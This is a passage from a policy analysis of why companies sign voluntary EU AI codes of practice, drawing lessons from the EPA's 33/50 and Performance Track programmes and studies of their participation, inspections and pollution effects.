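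Meta provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison. The same regulator offered it nearly the same relief in 2025 and 2026, but Meta refused to sign the first code and signed the second. Something other than the relief must therefore explain most of the difference, most plausibly how much each code demanded. Meta had already begun the watermarking covered by the 2026 code, whereas the 2025 Code would have opened its models to outside testing and its data collection to complaints from rights holders. The platforms' cuts to their Disinformation Code commitments support this explanation, because the platforms dropped the measures they liked least while keeping the relief on offer.

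Industry lobbyists also talked mostly about the burden of signing. When the 2025 Code came out, CCIA Europe, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, complained that signatories remained "at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories", according to Agence Europe. Amazon and Google still signed within weeks, so they can't have thought the disadvantage was very large.

The number of signatories depends mainly on how many organisations were eligible. Only a few dozen companies have much reason to sign a code for developers of general-purpose models, whereas almost any business that used AI could join the Pact. The 2026 code is open to any organisation that publishes deepfakes or certain AI-written text. Its 266 signatories include the National Bank of Romania, a Greek betting site and fourteen local offices of two advertising networks, McCann and Universal Media. A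 much smaller share of eligible organisations probably signed the 2026 code than signed the 2025 Code, which has about two dozen signatories.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of relief, because the schemes also differ in other ways. Anthropic was offered no relief for signing the Pact and some for signing the 2025 Code, but the Code was also far more demanding and covered its main business. By then, binding duties were close and its competitors were signing. Any of these differences could have changed its answer. Even Meta's two decisions differed in timing as well as cost, since the Commission's power to issue fines under the new rules was a year away in 2025 and five days away in 2026.

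The Disinformation Code avoids one of these problems, since its text stayed almost the same while its legal weight changed. But relief and audits arrived together, just as American politics shifted, so the cuts can't show how the platforms would have responded to relief alone. In a proper test, the Commission would offer similar companies the same commitments at the same time, but promise relief to only some of them. It has never done that and would have trouble justifying the unequal treatment.

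## American environmental programmes that offered lighter regulation

So few AI companies had to decide whether to sign the Code that statistics on their decisions are not much use. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has invited thousands of firms to join voluntary programmes, and inspectors were already visiting many of those firms. Researchers could therefore count who joined and check whether inspectors then visited them less often. Two of the programmes are useful to compare because one officially offered no relief from regulation and the other advertised it.

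### Who joined the 33/50 programme

In 1991 the EPA asked companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury. The targets were cuts of 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) reports that the EPA had invited 10,167 firms by 1995 and 1,294 had joined. Those that joined were 13% of the invited firms but had produced 59% of the releases in 1990.

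To join, a company only had to write a letter promising to cut any of the chemicals by any amount, and the EPA sent back a certificate. Coglianese and Nash (2014) point out in *Performance Track's Postmortem* that the EPA made no effort to find out whether individual companies kept their promises.

The EPA called the programme "enforcement neutral", meaning that it would not treat firms more leniently for joining or scrutinise them more closely for staying out. Innes and Sam suspected that regulators rewarded participants anyway, and that firms expected this. If so, the firms inspected most often had the most to gain and should have been the most likely to join.

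They tested this on 325 manufacturers that the EPA had invited in 1991. In the two years before the programme, the firms that joined averaged 13.5 inspections under the Clean Air Act, compared with 2.6 for the others. Much of the gap reflects size, since the firms that joined had about seven times as many employees. But after allowing for size, pollution, industry and other factors, a firm that had recently faced an enforcement action was still about 12 percentage points more likely to join. This is a large difference, given that about half the sample joined.

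Vidovic and Khanna (2011) report in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* that two other studies, which looked at individual plants, also found that those with more inspections or penalties were more likely to take part.

None of this shows why managers chose to join. A firm in trouble with regulators might have joined to improve its relationship with them without expecting fewer inspections, although the two motives are hard to separate even in principle.

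### Did participants get fewer inspections?

Innes and Sam also followed 1,257 plants from 1989 to 1995. The table gives the share of plants that had at least one inspection or enforcement action in an average year.

| | Participants, 1989–91 | Participants, 1992–95 | Others, 1989–91 | Others, 1992–95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 32.3% | 30.2% | 25.4% | 28.2% |
| Enforcement action | 5.2% | 7.5% | 6.1% | 10.6% |

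After adjusting for differences between the plants, they estimated that by 1995 joining had reduced inspections by 26% to 37%, depending on the statistical model, and the chance of an enforcement action by 44%. With a 26% cut, a typical plant would be inspected in slightly more than two years out of ten, instead of about three. That is a small reduction for one plant, but a large firm might have dozens of plants.

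The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because the estimates rely heavily on the adjustments. Average inspections per plant rose by about the same amount in both groups, and the finding of regulatory relief depends on the assumption that large firms would otherwise have seen a bigger increase. Participants may also have complied better with the law in ways the data don't capture, which would reduce enforcement actions without any favouritism.

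### Did the programme reduce pollution?

Participants' releases of the 17 chemicals covered by 33/50 fell by 59% between 1990 and 1996, but other firms' releases fell by 43%, so most of the participants' decline might have happened without the programme. If the programme did not reduce releases at all, regulators gave up some of their scrutiny for no environmental benefit.

Innes and Sam tracked pollution from 319 manufacturers from 1989 to 1995 and estimated that the programme cut participants' releases by more than 45% of their 1990 level. Their estimate allows for changes that affected every firm and for the possibility that firms already inclined to cut pollution were more likely to join. An earlier study by Khanna and Damon had put the reduction below 19%.

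*Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2007) reached the opposite conclusion. It studied manufacturers in 19 industry groups that the EPA had invited to join the programme in 1991, and found that emissions fell because of a trend independent of the programme. According to Innes and Sam, the effect that Khanna and Damon had found disappeared in this study once it accounted for changes over time.

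In a 2011 study of 2,034 plants belonging to 197 participating firms, Vidovic and Khanna compared plants that had made their own commitments to the EPA with plants that had not. Allowing for emissions that adjust gradually from year to year, they found no sign that the committed plants cut their releases more. This is weaker evidence against the programme than it looks, because a firm could keep its promise by cutting pollution at plants that had made no commitment. Of the two other plant-level studies, one reached the same result and the other found that participation reduced releases.

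The timing somewhat weakens Innes and Sam's case that the programme worked. They found that at least 70% of its effect came in the first year, which is quick for firms only starting to plan their cuts. But Sam, Khanna and Innes (2009), in *Voluntary Pollution Reduction Programs, Environmental Management, and Environmental Performance*, identified a plausible way the programme could have worked. Participation led firms to adopt a management system that treats pollution as a defect to be continually reduced.

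The dispute is still open, but a broader review by Darnall and Sides pooled nine studies of voluntary environmental programmes and found disappointing results, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). Regulatory relief could have persuaded firms to join 33/50 even if joining did little to change their behaviour.

### Performance Track

The EPA ran Performance Track from 2000 to 2009 and openly offered rewards for membership. Members were a low priority for routine inspections, could file some reports less often, and could store hazardous waste on site for longer. They also got publicity and meetings with senior officials.

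The programme was for individual sites, such as factories, and its requirements were much stricter than those of 33/50. Applicants needed a clean legal record and a formal system for managing their environmental effects. They also had to keep in touch with the local community and set goals, usually four, that went beyond the law. The application form was 29 pages long. The EPA accepted 783 of 1,044 applications over the programme's life, and 547 sites were members at the end. Coglianese and Nash estimated that those members made up less than 0.1% of the sites in the United States that needed environmental permits.

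The relief was worth little to members. Coglianese and Nash calculate from an EPA estimate that it saved the average member about $1,350 a year. That figure may be too high, because the EPA's total was $700,000 over three years, which comes to less than $800 a year for each of the roughly 300 members in 2004. In a 2006 survey, members ranked relief last among twelve possible reasons for joining. About half of them held no major environmental permit, and 37 were post offices, so many had few inspections to avoid.

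Coglianese and Nash ran their own survey, which also covered plants that had never applied. They received 678 replies, from about a third of the applicants they reached and a fifth of the non-applicants. The table shows how important each group considered some benefits and costs of voluntary programmes, with higher scores meaning more important.

| | Applied to Performance Track | Never applied |
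|---|---|---|
| Exemption from inspections | 3.23 | 3.22 |
| Less frequent reporting | 3.42 | 3.51 |
| Recognition as a top performer | 4.19 | 3.58 |
| Time spent on paperwork | 3.02 | 3.44 |
| Closer government scrutiny | 2.55 | 3.24 |

Plants that applied and plants that didn't valued regulatory relief about equally, so it can't explain why only some applied. Those that stayed out cared less about recognition and worried more about paperwork. They also worried more that joining would bring closer scrutiny, although the EPA was promising less.

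The researchers and a colleague interviewed managers at five members and five non-members of similar size in the same industries, all with clean legal records. The members' managers had more support from their bosses for joining such programmes and were keener to build relationships with regulators and neighbours. The other managers preferred to get on with their work. Coglianese and Nash call the members "extroverts". The survey supports this description, since 75% of applicants were active in some other voluntary programme, compared with 31% of the plants that had never applied.

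### Were the members better than other plants?

The EPA called Performance Track's members top performers, but it never collected comparable data on plants that hadn't applied. Its internal watchdog, the Inspector General, made a rough comparison in 2007. Of 27 members with data on toxic releases, 22 released less than the average for their industry. But 13 of 35 members had more problems obeying the law than average. Only two of 30 had met all the goals they had set themselves, though the EPA replied that many of those goals were deliberately ambitious.

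Members were probably somewhat better than average, but calling them "top performers" was an exaggeration. In Innes and Sam's sample, firms that joined 33/50 had reduced their releases by 18.5% in the two years before 1991, compared with 35.5% for non-participants. This is evidence against critics' suspicion that firms joined because they had already made most of the cuts.

### How Performance Track ended

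The EPA had trouble delivering the modest relief it had promised, because American states carry out much of the enforcement of federal environmental law. By September 2006 only fifteen states had agreed to make members a low priority for inspections, and four of those attached conditions. The EPA judged states partly by how many inspections they did, which gave them a reason to refuse. Three of the five members in the interview study were inspected in 2003 or 2004.

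When the EPA proposed more generous rewards for Performance Track members in 2005, environmental groups objected that members hadn't earned them, and the agency made only small changes. In December 2008 the *Philadelphia Inquirer* published a critical front-page investigation of the programme. It quoted Lisa Jackson calling Performance Track one of those "window-dressing programs". Six days later President-elect Barack Obama announced that he would nominate her to run the EPA. In March 2009 she announced the end of the programme, and by the end of June the agency had told its staff to stop giving members special treatment.

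### What carries over to the Code

Different joining requirements can explain why the two programmes seem to give conflicting evidence on whether relief attracts firms. A firm that faced frequent inspections could join 33/50 with a letter and stood to gain noticeably, even though nobody had promised it anything. A plant that joined Performance Track had to do far more for a saving of perhaps $1,000 a year. Relief can therefore bring firms in, but only if it is large compared with what they must do to join.

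The cost of complying with the Code is much closer to that of Performance Track, especially for companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter. But a leading AI developer has far more reason to expect a regulator's attention than a post office does, so lighter regulation should be worth more to it. The results of 33/50 suggest that companies that have had trouble with the regulator should be the most eager to sign. The Commission had fined both Google and Meta, but of the two only Google signed.

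The plants that never applied to Performance Track worried that joining would attract closer scrutiny. After the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, a cautious company might well conclude the same about signing the Code.

Neither American programme reliably picked out the best performers, so the AI Office shouldn't treat a signature as proof of good conduct. Google and Microsoft also fit the description of extroverts rather well, since they joined even the AI Pact, which offered no regulatory relief.

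The AI Office should find it easier than the EPA did to deliver regulatory relief, because it supervises model providers itself and does not have to persuade states. But its promises are no safer from politics, since a serious incident at a signatory could make lighter treatment as embarrassing for the Commission as Performance Track became for the EPA.

Scale is the biggest difference between the American programmes and the Code. The EPA could leave 547 sites alone and still have hundreds of thousands to inspect. The AI Office oversees so few leading developers that ignoring the signatories would mean neglecting most of its job. It can ask signatories easier questions, but it probably can't ask them many fewer.

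American firms could also estimate what fewer inspections would be worth, because inspectors were already visiting around 30% of the plants in Innes and Sam's study each year. The AI Office had no comparable record of enforcement in July 2025, so a company deciding whether to sign had to guess how strict the Office would normally be before it could guess how much signing would help.

Both American programmes asked firms to do more than the law required, and a firm that declined could carry on as before. But an AI company that declines the Code still has to prove that it complies with the Act, so the American experience may understate how many companies an offer like the Commission's can attract.
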